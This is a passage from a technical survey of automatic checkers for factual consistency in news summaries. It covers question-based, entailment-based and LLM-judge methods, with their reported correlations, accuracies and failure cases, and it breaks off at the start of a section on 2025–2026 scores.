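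### Agreement with human judgement

Researchers have mostly tested these checkers by correlating their scores with human ratings. The table gives the results from each checker's own paper, separately for CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which mostly stay close to the source's wording, and XSum summaries, which are heavily reworded. Q² is missing because its tests used dialogue.

| Checker | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
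|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| FEQA | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| QuestEval, combined score | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval, support score only | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| QAFactEval | 0.61 to 0.68 (three collections) | 0.29 to 0.44 (three collections) |

Every checker agreed less with people on the reworded summaries, which also have the most errors. A correlation of 0.17 means the human ratings account for only about 3% of the variation in the checker's scores (0.17² ≈ 0.03).

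The rows come from different summaries and different raters, so they cannot be used to rank the checkers. Scialom and colleagues ran their own version of QAGS on SummEval and got a correlation of 0.20, far below the 0.55 that Wang and colleagues had reported for their own CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Fabbri and colleagues measured 0.51 for QuestEval on the summaries from Wang and colleagues, slightly less than the older QAGS.

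The comparison is fairer for XSum, because three of the papers used the same 239 summaries. The correlation was 0.17 for QAGS, 0.29 for QuestEval and 0.44 for QAFactEval. With a sample of this size, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the gap between QAGS and QAFactEval is unlikely to be due to chance.

Raters' mistakes probably explain some of the remaining disagreement, since even a perfect checker would correlate poorly with ratings that contain many mistakes. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of those 239 summaries, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.34, compared with 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries in the same study.

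The 373 sentence pairs that Falke and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison between QAGS and people. QAGS ranked the correct sentence above the incorrect one in 72.1% of the pairs, while crowd workers got 83.9% of them right. Random guessing would get about 50% right.

### The failure on one-sentence BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues tried the method on their 2,500 XSum summaries and got a much worse result than any in the table. They generated 3,704 questions with answers, about 1.5 per summary, and had a reading model look for the answers in the articles. It found the expected answer to between 19% and 23% of the questions, depending on who or what wrote the summaries. The rank correlation between these results and the raters' judgements of faithfulness was 0.044, which is close to zero. Counting the words that a summary shared with the journalist's sentence gave 0.197, and an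 entailment model reached 0.431.

They proposed three causes, which could add up:

- The question-writing model had learned from text written by people, but here it had to work from the output of summarisation programs.
- When a summary contains an invented claim, the question may contain it too.
- Matching answers may simply be poor evidence of faithfulness when a single sentence sums up a whole article.

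In one example, a summary said that Leeds United recovered from 2-0 down to beat Huddersfield in the first round of the EFL Cup. Raters had marked part of this as unsupported. The program asked which team Leeds had beaten in the first round of the cup. Using the article, the reading model gave the expected answer, "Huddersfield town", so the unfaithful summary passed.

The question assumes that Leeds won and that the match was in the first round. A reading model can find the name of Leeds's opponent whether or not those details are right. The question also doesn't check the comeback from 2-0 down. Another summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program's question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer in the article was "coal".

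Asking more questions would probably not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of questions from 5 to 50, the correlation for QAGS rose from 0.42 to 0.58 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 on XSum.

Better components help more. On the judgements that Maynez and colleagues had collected, Fabbri and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.29 for QAFactEval and 0.45 for QuestEval. They used a different kind of correlation, and scores based on the share of marked words, so the rise from 0.044 is not exact, but it is too large to come from that alone. Over all six collections in SummaC, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% on new data, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. (The paper's "14%" improvement is relative. In percentage points it is 9.6.)

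But on the Maynez summaries, QAFactEval scored only 63.1% on the same measure and QuestEval 61.9%, not far above guessing. Good components therefore fixed much of the problem in general, but less of it on the summaries where Maynez and colleagues had found it.

### Finding the words that are wrong

The method is attractive partly because it seems to show the reasons for its verdicts. A user can look up which question failed and correct that part of the summary. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, calls question-based checks easier to interpret than entailment checks for this reason, but also computationally intensive.

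Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested whether the failed questions point to the errors. They used 346 news summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words, and compared QuestEval and QAFactEval with a trivial rule, which flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the source. The rule located errors better than either checker in all three sets of summaries, including one where both checkers had been better than the rule at judging whole summaries.

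The main reason is the second cause that Maynez and colleagues suggested. One summary said that a person had been collecting matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The article mentioned the labels but not the 15 years. To check the labels, the program asked "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't describe anyone collecting anything for 15 years, so the correct response is that there is no answer, which leads the program to mark "matchbox labels" as the error.

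In one set of XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about unfaithful summaries contained an added detail that the source did not support. The figure was 45% for QuestEval, whose questions are shorter. Among the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 93% of supported phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65% when it contained an unsupported addition.

These misplaced flags don't make the verdict on the whole summary wrong, because the summary is unfaithful anyway. They may even make the verdict more accurate, since one invented detail can make several questions fail and lower the average score. That would explain how a checker can be fairly good at judging summaries but bad at identifying what is wrong with them. Better scores for judging whole summaries, such as QAFactEval's, are therefore not evidence that the checker has found the errors.

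Shorter questions avoid some inherited errors but can be too vague. If a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, a checker might ask "Where was there heavy rain?" The source also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the reading model may reasonably name those instead, and the checker will then flag Cambridgeshire even though it is correct.

To test whether better questions would solve the problem, Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of various lengths about phrases in 150 summaries. At no length did these questions locate errors better than QAFactEval's own. Picking the best question for each phrase did improve the results, but that required knowing which phrases were wrong, which is information a checker doesn't have.

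The method also misses many errors. In these summaries, about a quarter of the wrong words, such as wrong verbs, were outside names and noun phrases, so they were never the answer to a question. A question about another phrase might include a wrong verb and fail because of it, but the program would then mark the other phrase as the error.

### Language models that write the questions

Researchers still used question-based checks in 2025 and 2026, but with large language models in place of the separately trained components. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write four to ten questions about a summary, with answers, and then answer the same questions from the source. The model is prompted to write "how" and "why" questions as well as questions about names and dates, which should catch some of the errors that questions based on noun phrases miss. The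 paper uses the older QuestEval as a baseline.

The tests covered documents of 400 to 27,000 words. In the best result on long documents, the checker's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.683 with human judgements of faithfulness. Ignoring ties, this means that the checker and the raters put about 84% of pairs of summaries in the same order. The figure doesn't show how much the method has improved, because it's the best of several results and a different measure from the correlations reported for QAGS and its successors.

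LongSumEval also uses failed questions to correct the summary. For each mismatch, it records the question, the summary's answer and the source's answer, then uses this list to instruct a language model on what to revise. Nguyen and colleagues report that faithfulness scores rose by up to 47% for summaries that started out poor. These appear to be the checker's own scores, which could rise just because the revisions target the mismatches it found.

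The findings of Kamoi and colleagues matter more here than when a check only gives a verdict, because if a question flags the wrong phrase, the model could change a correct statement. They tested much weaker models. A current model might notice that the source mentions the matchbox labels but not the 15 years, but LongSumEval's prompt asks for a concise answer or the word "UNANSWERABLE", which leaves little room to say so.

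*PlainQAFact* (2025) adapts the method to summaries of medical research for the general public. These summaries often explain terms that the original abstract does not, and an ordinary check would count every explanation as unsupported. GPT-4o therefore first identifies the sentences that contain information from outside the abstract, and the checker retrieves further material to verify them. For these sentences, the checker tests truth rather than faithfulness to the abstract.

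*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses yes/no questions. For the summary about the guard, one question could be "Did the guard slip at St James's Palace?" The answer is yes according to the summary and no according to the source. The program compares only these answers, so the shared word "Palace" doesn't raise the summary's score. The study also tests the model by measuring how often its answer from the summary matches the answer it gave when it wrote the question. Any mismatch between these two answers must be the model's mistake. Very short summaries are still hard to check because they sometimes contain too little to ask about.

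A yes/no question of this kind contains the whole claim, so answering it from the source is nearly the same as deciding whether the source implies the claim. Kamoi and colleagues had already noticed this in QAFactEval, whose long questions repeat most of a sentence and leave out only the answer. They called it a weak form of entailment and advised designers of future checkers to test for entailment directly.

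## Checking whether the source entails the summary

An entailment checker takes a passage and a statement and estimates the probability that the statement follows from the passage. It doesn't write questions or extract answers, so it avoids the errors those steps introduce.

### What an entailment model learns

In this field, the passage is the "premise" and the statement is the "hypothesis". The model learns from pairs of sentences that people have labelled. Take the premise "A guard slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace." Three hypotheses could have these labels:

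- **Entailment:** "A guard slipped."
- **Contradiction:** "The guard stayed on his feet."
- **Neutral:** "The guard was injured." This may be true, but the premise doesn't settle it.

The model reads the two sentences together and gives each label a score *z*. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(label *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Scores of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). Training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A summariser is trained the same way, using the probability of the correct word.

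To check a summary, the program uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The summary passes only if the label is entailment, because a claim is unsupported whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. The other two labels, contradiction and neutral, don't correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Calling Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate" was an intrinsic error, but the article didn't contradict it, so the correct label would be neutral.

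The best-known training collections, SNLI and MNLI, mostly pair one sentence with another, and SNLI's premises are image captions, while a news article has dozens of sentences. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested an MNLI-trained model with whole articles as premises and single summary sentences as hypotheses. Its balanced accuracy on 503 real summary sentences was 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

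### From whole articles to pairs of sentences

An entailment model that compares a whole summary with a whole article can miss an unsupported sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both full texts, the model still put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

Their remedy is to give the model only pairs of single sentences, as in its training. The program pairs every article sentence with every summary sentence and records the probability of entailment for each pair:

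| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in the column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

It then keeps the highest number in each column, which is the best support that any article sentence gives to that summary sentence. The score of the whole summary is the average of these:

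(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67.

In general, if *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that article sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the score is

(1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ.

Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. The user can also see from the column maxima which summary sentence failed, and from the rest of its column that no article sentence came close to supporting it.

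Averaging the sentence scores can hide a very low one. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, almost the same as the misleading 0.91. Using the lowest score instead would avoid this, but then a single mistake by the model could make a good summary fail.

Taking the highest number in each column also makes unsupported claims easier to miss in long articles. Suppose that the model wrongly gives a high probability to 0.5% of unrelated sentence pairs. If these mistakes are independent, an unsupported claim has a 15% chance of appearing supported by at least one sentence in an article of 33 sentences, and a 39% chance in one of 100.

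Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses the whole column. It counts how many of the column's probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns those counts into a score. With five ranges instead of 50, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. Over six collections of labelled summaries, balanced accuracy averaged 72.1% for the simple version and 74.4% for the trained version. Both were much faster than question-based checks, processing about 435 articles a minute compared with 23 for QuestEval on the same hardware.

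How much splitting helps depends on the entailment model. The table gives the simple version's balanced accuracy (in percent) with two models, one trained only on MNLI and the other also trained on VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

| Article split into | Summary split into | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
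| Sentences | Not split | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Blocks of two sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Splitting only one of the texts improved the MNLI model's score by a point or two, while splitting both improved it by 14. The other model did just as well with whole articles. So whole-article input is a serious problem for some entailment models but not all, and better training data can remove much of the problem.

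Splitting the texts also can't make up for a weak model. In 2019, Falke and colleagues compared summaries and articles sentence by sentence and found that choosing summaries by entailment could increase the number of errors. When Laban and colleagues used the older type of model from that study in their own method, it scored only 56.9%.

### Claims that need two sentences

Some faithful claims follow only from two or more source sentences together. Suppose an article says "Maria Lopez has run the harbour museum since 2019" and, several paragraphs later, "The museum will close in May." The summary says "Maria Lopez's museum will close in May." Lopez appears only in the first sentence and the closure only in the second. An entailment model that compares the summary with each sentence separately might give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 (invented figures). If the check uses the highest probability,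 the claim fails at 0.30, although the two sentences together imply it.

Larger blocks solve this only when both sentences fall into the same block. Laban and colleagues' two-sentence blocks do not overlap, so sentences 2 and 3 of an article end up in different blocks. Using these blocks raised the trained version's score from 74.4% to 74.7%. The gain may be small because the evidence for many claims that depend on two sentences was further apart, so it doesn't show that such claims are rare.

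Reading sentences in isolation can also let an error through. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, gives an example from a broadcast interview about delayed flights. One speaker expects airlines to claim that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. Another, Trippler, replies "I believe those are in their control", then adds that he understands about the weather but not about labour. The summary says experts disagree with the airlines about both. Trippler's first sentence seems to support this, but only the next few words show that he accepts the excuse about the weather.

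The summary sentence also contains four claims: the airlines' view of the weather, their view of labour problems, and the experts' disagreement on each. Three are right, so a checker that gives one verdict per sentence has to detect a single error among mostly correct claims.

### Training on artificial errors

Kryściński and colleagues kept the whole article as the premise because evidence can be spread over several sentences. They trained a new model, FactCC, to handle such input. They had no large collection of labelled summaries, and their attempt to collect one from crowd workers failed because the workers agreed with each other too little, so they created artificial errors to train the model on.

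Their program picks a sentence from a news article, which is certain to be faithful. It makes further faithful examples by translating the sentence into another language and back. To make unfaithful ones, it does one of the following:

- It swaps a name for another name from the article, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- It swaps a number or date in the same way.
- It changes a pronoun, such as "his" to "your".
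- It adds or removes a "not".

It also repeats or deletes random words in some sentences without changing their labels, so that clumsy wording alone doesn't count as an error. Trained on these examples, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on the 503 real summary sentences, compared with 51.5% for the MNLI model.

Those sentences came from summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Goyal and Durrett tested whether the method works elsewhere in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). They trained several checkers on FactCC's kind of error, and others on poor paraphrases by a language model, which they expected to contain more realistic errors. All the checkers scored above 90% on new artificial examples. On real CNN and Daily Mail summaries, those trained on FactCC's kind of error scored between 72% and 77%. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues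 had labelled, no checker of either type scored above 54%.

Real errors differed from FactCC's swaps. When Goyal and Durrett classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, 60% were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's swaps can't produce these because they take the new name or number from the article itself. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries had mostly intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information in the article, but many came from shortening or merging sentences, and swapping one name doesn't create errors like that. In one such summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

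A small number of human labels worked better than tens of thousands of artificial ones. Goyal and Durrett trained models on 2,000 of the labelled XSum summaries and tested them on the other 500. A model that learned only whether each summary was faithful scored 65.6%, while one that learned from the words raters had marked scored 78.7%. The second model judges each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its object, and fails the summary if any link lacks support. It found 75% of the words raters had marked, and 58% of the words it flagged were ones raters had marked.

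The best checker trained on human XSum labels scored only 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Realistic labels therefore don't produce a general checker if they all come from one kind of summary, so it is risky to apply such a checker to a new field without testing it there.

SummaC's trained version also learned from FactCC's artificial errors, but it scored higher than FactCC on the labelled XSum summaries (66.4% compared with 57.6%). Its training adjusted only 50 weights and left the entailment model unchanged, which probably gave it less opportunity to learn patterns specific to artificial errors.

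### AlignScore, MiniCheck and later small checkers

Zha and colleagues trained AlignScore, released in 2023, on 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact-checking and paraphrase. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe how it works and where it fails in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, roughly 260 words, and the summary into sentences. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores, as SummaC does. The larger chunks give it a chance to combine information from nearby source sentences.

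AlignScore could still fail on tiny changes. One passage said that Napoleon had married the Archduchess Marie Louise. A claim that misspelled her name as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. Another passage gave the height of some mountains as about "2,000 ft". Removing the comma from this figure in a claim lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi cleaned AlignScore's training data and used only about a tenth of it, switched to a newer base model already trained on entailment, and added examples with altered names and numbers. Their version averaged 83.1% on four benchmarks, against 79.6% for AlignScore. These scores are the probability that the checker rates a faithful text above an unfaithful one, so guessing would give 50%. The smaller, cleaner data set accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, it raised the score from 83.2% to 84.1% with AlignScore's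 base model unchanged, and all the changes together raised it to 86.4%.

MiniCheck's training data directly addresses claims that need several sentences. FactCC's data could not teach this well, because every claim began as a single sentence of the article. For some of MiniCheck's examples, language models build the source around the claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into separate facts.
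2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all these sentences in other words. The claim and this passage form a faithful example.
4. GPT-4 writes the passage again with one of the sentences left out. If the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the same claim and the new passage form an unfaithful example.

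For the claim about Maria Lopez's museum, one passage would mention both her job and the closure, and another would leave out her job. The claim's wording is the same in both examples, so the model can't learn to recognise an error from the claim alone and has to check whether the passage supports every part of it.

Other examples start from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence, and the program then deletes source sentences one at a time to find which facts lose their support. Together the two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 pairs from ANLI, a collection of entailment examples that people wrote and earlier models got wrong.

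*MiniCheck* reports that the largest of the original MiniChecks, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost and beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points. But GPT-4 helped produce the labels, so the small model may have inherited some of GPT-4's mistakes. The artificial passages were also short, averaging fewer than 200 words. That may partly explain why MiniCheck flagged so many faithful summaries in Subbiah and colleagues' experiment, where the stories were about four times as long.

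Later small checkers again differ from their predecessors mainly in their training data. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a checker that also explains its verdicts, describes several of them. A larger version of MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples written by a large Llama model. FactCG has only 435 million parameters and was trained on claims that require several steps of reasoning across a graph of connected facts. ClearCheck has 8 billion parameters and was also trained on reasoning written by the large Llama model, so it is a small language model used as a judge rather than a plain entailment classifier.

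The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was still competitive in late 2025. On a benchmark of summaries and other kinds of text, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck, 76.5% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much larger but was already an old model by then. On the benchmark's four summary collections alone, the averages are 74.4%, 73.6% and 75.2%, respectively. All three models did worst on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, scoring between 65% and 68%.

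Plain entailment models also remain in use because they are cheap to run. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a benchmark of lightweight checkers, still includes them alongside newer methods.

### Choosing summaries by entailment

Maynez and colleagues tested entailment on their 2,500 labelled XSum summaries before most of these designs existed. They trained a BERT model on MNLI and gave it the whole article with each one-sentence summary. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with the raters' judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with the journalist's own sentence.

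A correlation of 0.431 is moderate, and the model's yes/no verdicts were too lenient for every program and for the journalists. For example, it classed 41.8% of BERTS2S's summaries as entailed, while raters found only 26.9% faithful. The scores were still useful for ranking summaries, even though the model had never trained on whole articles. The one-sentence summaries were at least similar in length to the hypotheses in its training data.

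For each article, Maynez and colleagues kept whichever of the four programs' summaries had the highest entailment probability. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S, the best single program, which is about 23 more faithful summaries out of 500. Training the entailment model further on the raters' labels added only 0.2 percentage points.

The selected summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the journalists' sentences, fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the other three programs had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S.

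Maynez and colleagues also point out that entailment is easy to game. A sentence copied from the source always follows from the source. In SummaC's table, a copied sentence would have a probability near 1 in its column, so an article's least important line would score as well as a perfect summary. The check is right to pass this line because it is faithful, but a program can get top scores without summarising anything. Maynez and colleagues recommend combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares the summary with one written by a person.

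A program trained to raise its entailment score could learn to copy the source, or to leave out anything that might be wrong. Choosing among four finished summaries carries little of this risk, because none of the programs that wrote them was trained to score well on entailment.

### Entailment as a training reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tested whether that happens. They first trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on XSum in the ordinary way. T5 then wrote summaries, an entailment model of the same size scored each one against its article, and further training made high-scoring summaries more likely.

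To stop the summariser from drifting towards useless but safe sentences, they added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The total reward for a summary *S* of a source *D* is

(1 − *α*) log *P*(entailment | *D*, *S*) + *α* log [*p*₀(*S* | *D*) / *p*(*S* | *D*)],

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability of writing *S*, *p* is the current model's, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 0.1, raising the entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 1.98 to the reward. Making a summary ten times as likely as it was under the original model subtracts 0.23. With *α* = 0.2, the gain is 1.76 and the penalty 0.46.

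Three raters then judged each program's summaries of 100 articles, answering yes or no to each question. They were to answer no for even a slight fault. The other rows come from automatic measures on the full test set.

| | Before | Strong penalty (*α* = 0.2) | Weak penalty (*α* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the entailment model (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Judged faithful by raters (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
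| Judged to contain the important information (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Judged concise (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Summary words that occur in the article (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density of copying | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

The share of faithful summaries doubled with the weak penalty, though the two settings also differed in how much randomness they allowed when writing. Roit and colleagues also tried using the entailment model only to remove unfaithful examples from the training data, which raised the share that raters judged faithful to just 31.3%.

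A slightly larger share of the summaries' words came from the article, but the density of copying (roughly the average length of a copied stretch) stayed below 1. So the model had not learned to copy whole sentences.

The summaries also became shorter and less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's verdict changed during training with the strong penalty, mostly from fail to pass. In 27, the new summary left out a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

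Raters still judged that more of the new summaries contained the important information. Many of the lost details may have been unsupported or minor. A yes/no question about importance also doesn't measure how much information a summary contains, so it could miss a gradual loss of detail.

With the same settings, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the journalists' sentences. Such short summaries were an easy way to get a high reward, and the larger models mostly avoided them. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger original model is better at assigning a low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective.

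The entailment model passed 94.7% of the trained summarizer's summaries, but raters found only 56.6% faithful. Before training, the entailment model failed 36.1% of the summaries while raters found 72.7% unfaithful, so it caught at most roughly half of the unfaithful ones. After training with the weak penalty, it failed 5.3% while raters found 43.4% unfaithful, so it caught at most roughly 12%. Training had removed many of the errors that the entailment model could detect, and it couldn't detect most of those that remained. A developer who used the same model for training and evaluation would have seen an error rate of about 5% instead of 43%.

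Roit and colleagues inspected the 39 summaries from the weak-penalty model that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, often a name, number or job title that was not in the article. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The entailment model had passed most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on its own background knowledge instead of the article. If so, it would miss plausible additions more often than absurd ones.

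Goyal and Durrett used a checker to mark unsupported words in the journalists' sentences. They then trained the summariser as usual but skipped those words, rather than using the checker as a reward. This removes the incentive to guess details that the article lacks. In Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of summaries of 50 articles, the average share of "faithful" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

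*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses pairs of summaries instead of a reward. It adds errors to a copy of a good summary and trains a small language model to prefer the original. For a model with 500 million parameters, the faithfulness score rose from 0.72 to 0.77, and an LLM judge's rating of completeness rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.66. At 7 billion parameters, preference training gave the same faithfulness score, 0.96, as ordinary training on the good summaries alone.

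The small model's score also depended on the kind of error in the rejected summaries. It was 0.71 when they contained only altered names and other facts, slightly below the 0.73 from ordinary training. It reached 0.77 only when they also contained a little invented information, and fell back to 0.71 when they contained a lot. Lakara and colleagues think that heavy changes alter a summary's style, so the model learns to prefer the style of the original rather than its faithfulness.

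## Language models prompted to judge summaries

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a source, a summary and a prompt asking whether the source supports the summary. It needs no special training. A user can change what counts as an error by rewriting the prompt, so two judges may disagree only because their prompts differ.

### One verdict or several

The simplest method is to prompt the model for one yes/no verdict on the whole summary. Many prompts have the model explain its reasoning first. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own output, has the model write an explanation and then choose one of five answers, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". The order matters because a language model writes one word at a time, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it.

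A graded rating of general quality is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) planted eight kinds of error in news summaries and had two small models, both trained as judges, rate the summaries from 1 to 5. One of them, Themis, typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or a reversed meaning. It typically gave a 3 to summaries with a wrong number or date, and also to those with a spelling mistake. The study kept only summaries whose rating changed when the error was added, so it doesn't show how often the judges overlook errors.

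A judge can also work through the summary in smaller pieces. The developers of *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) found that it helped to give the model one sentence at a time, with a list of error types. Other procedures split each sentence into claims and judge every claim. *HalluScan* (2026) then calculates

faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of claims.

Under the strict rule, a single unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful.

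### Splitting a sentence into claims

Suppose a source says: "The engineer Ana Rivera told the council in May that the bridge was safe. In June, inspectors found cracks in two beams and closed it. It reopened in August." (The example is invented.) A summary says: "Rivera said the bridge was safe, but inspectors closed it in June after finding cracks." This is faithful, and a careful split gives four supported claims:

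1. Rivera said that the bridge was safe.
2. Inspectors found cracks in the bridge.
3. Inspectors closed the bridge in June.
4. They closed it after finding the cracks.

A careless split turns the first claim into "The bridge was safe." The judge rejects this claim because the source doesn't support it. The score drops to 75%, and the sentence fails under the strict rule even though it is faithful.

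Splitting a summary into separate claims can also hide an error in the order of events. For example, a summary might read "The bridge reopened in August, and then inspectors found cracks" when the inspectors found the cracks before the reopening. The separate claims "The bridge reopened in August" and "Inspectors found cracks" would both be supported, because neither includes the order.

Programs that split text into separate claims can make strange mistakes. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), one method turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Newer prompts are designed to keep the context. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) adds details such as cause, sequence and provenance to claims that need them. The one in *LOOMSUM* (2026) lets a claim span several sentences when words like "this increase" or "as a result"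 connect them.

The number of claims in a text also depends on the method used to count them. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. One wrong claim would therefore lower the score by about 5 points with the first method and 3 with the second.

More claims also mean more chances of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues split summary sentences from two collections into about five claims each. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will fail 9.6% of faithful sentences with five claims and 26% of faithful summaries with 15.

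*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the procedures on four collections of labelled summaries. The table gives each judge's average balanced accuracy in percent.

| Judge | List of claims | Whole summary, prompt from FACTS Grounding | Whole summary, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
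| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

Splitting raised the smallest model's score by about nine points and slightly lowered the others'. The larger Llama did the splitting for all of them, so the smallest model did not do the whole task on its own. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

*FaithLens* better isolates the effect of splitting, because it had GPT-4.1 split the texts and changed nothing else in the test. The scores of five LLM judges changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. Rewriting the texts so that they made sense without their context changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. But the texts were already short claims, so there was less to gain than with whole summaries.

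### Naming the words that are wrong

Like a question-based checker, an LLM judge can correctly report that a summary contains an unsupported claim while pointing to the wrong detail. That verdict counts as a success only if the judge isn't required to locate the error.

*C2-Faith* (2026) measured the difference between detecting an error and locating it, using step-by-step reasoning instead of summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the planted errors but located only 55.8% exactly, while o4-mini detected 92.0% and located 68.0% exactly. DeepSeek also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered texts, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini, so some of DeepSeek's correct detections probably came from flagging so many texts.

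It can be unclear which words in a summary are wrong. If Rivera inspected a bridge and Hale inspected a tunnel, the error in "Rivera inspected the tunnel" could be either the name or the structure. Two judges could both understand the error but mark different words. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* therefore has the judge describe each error in its own words. The paper attributes low recall to a yes/no step in the procedure, presumably because a judge that answers "no error" at that step never describes one.

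Schmidtová and colleagues found that some language models marked too many errors and others too few in the hotel descriptions that crowd workers had struggled with.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*FaithLens* tested LLM judges on a cleaned-up benchmark that includes four sets of summaries. The scores below are macro-F1, in percent. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful texts and one for unfaithful texts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

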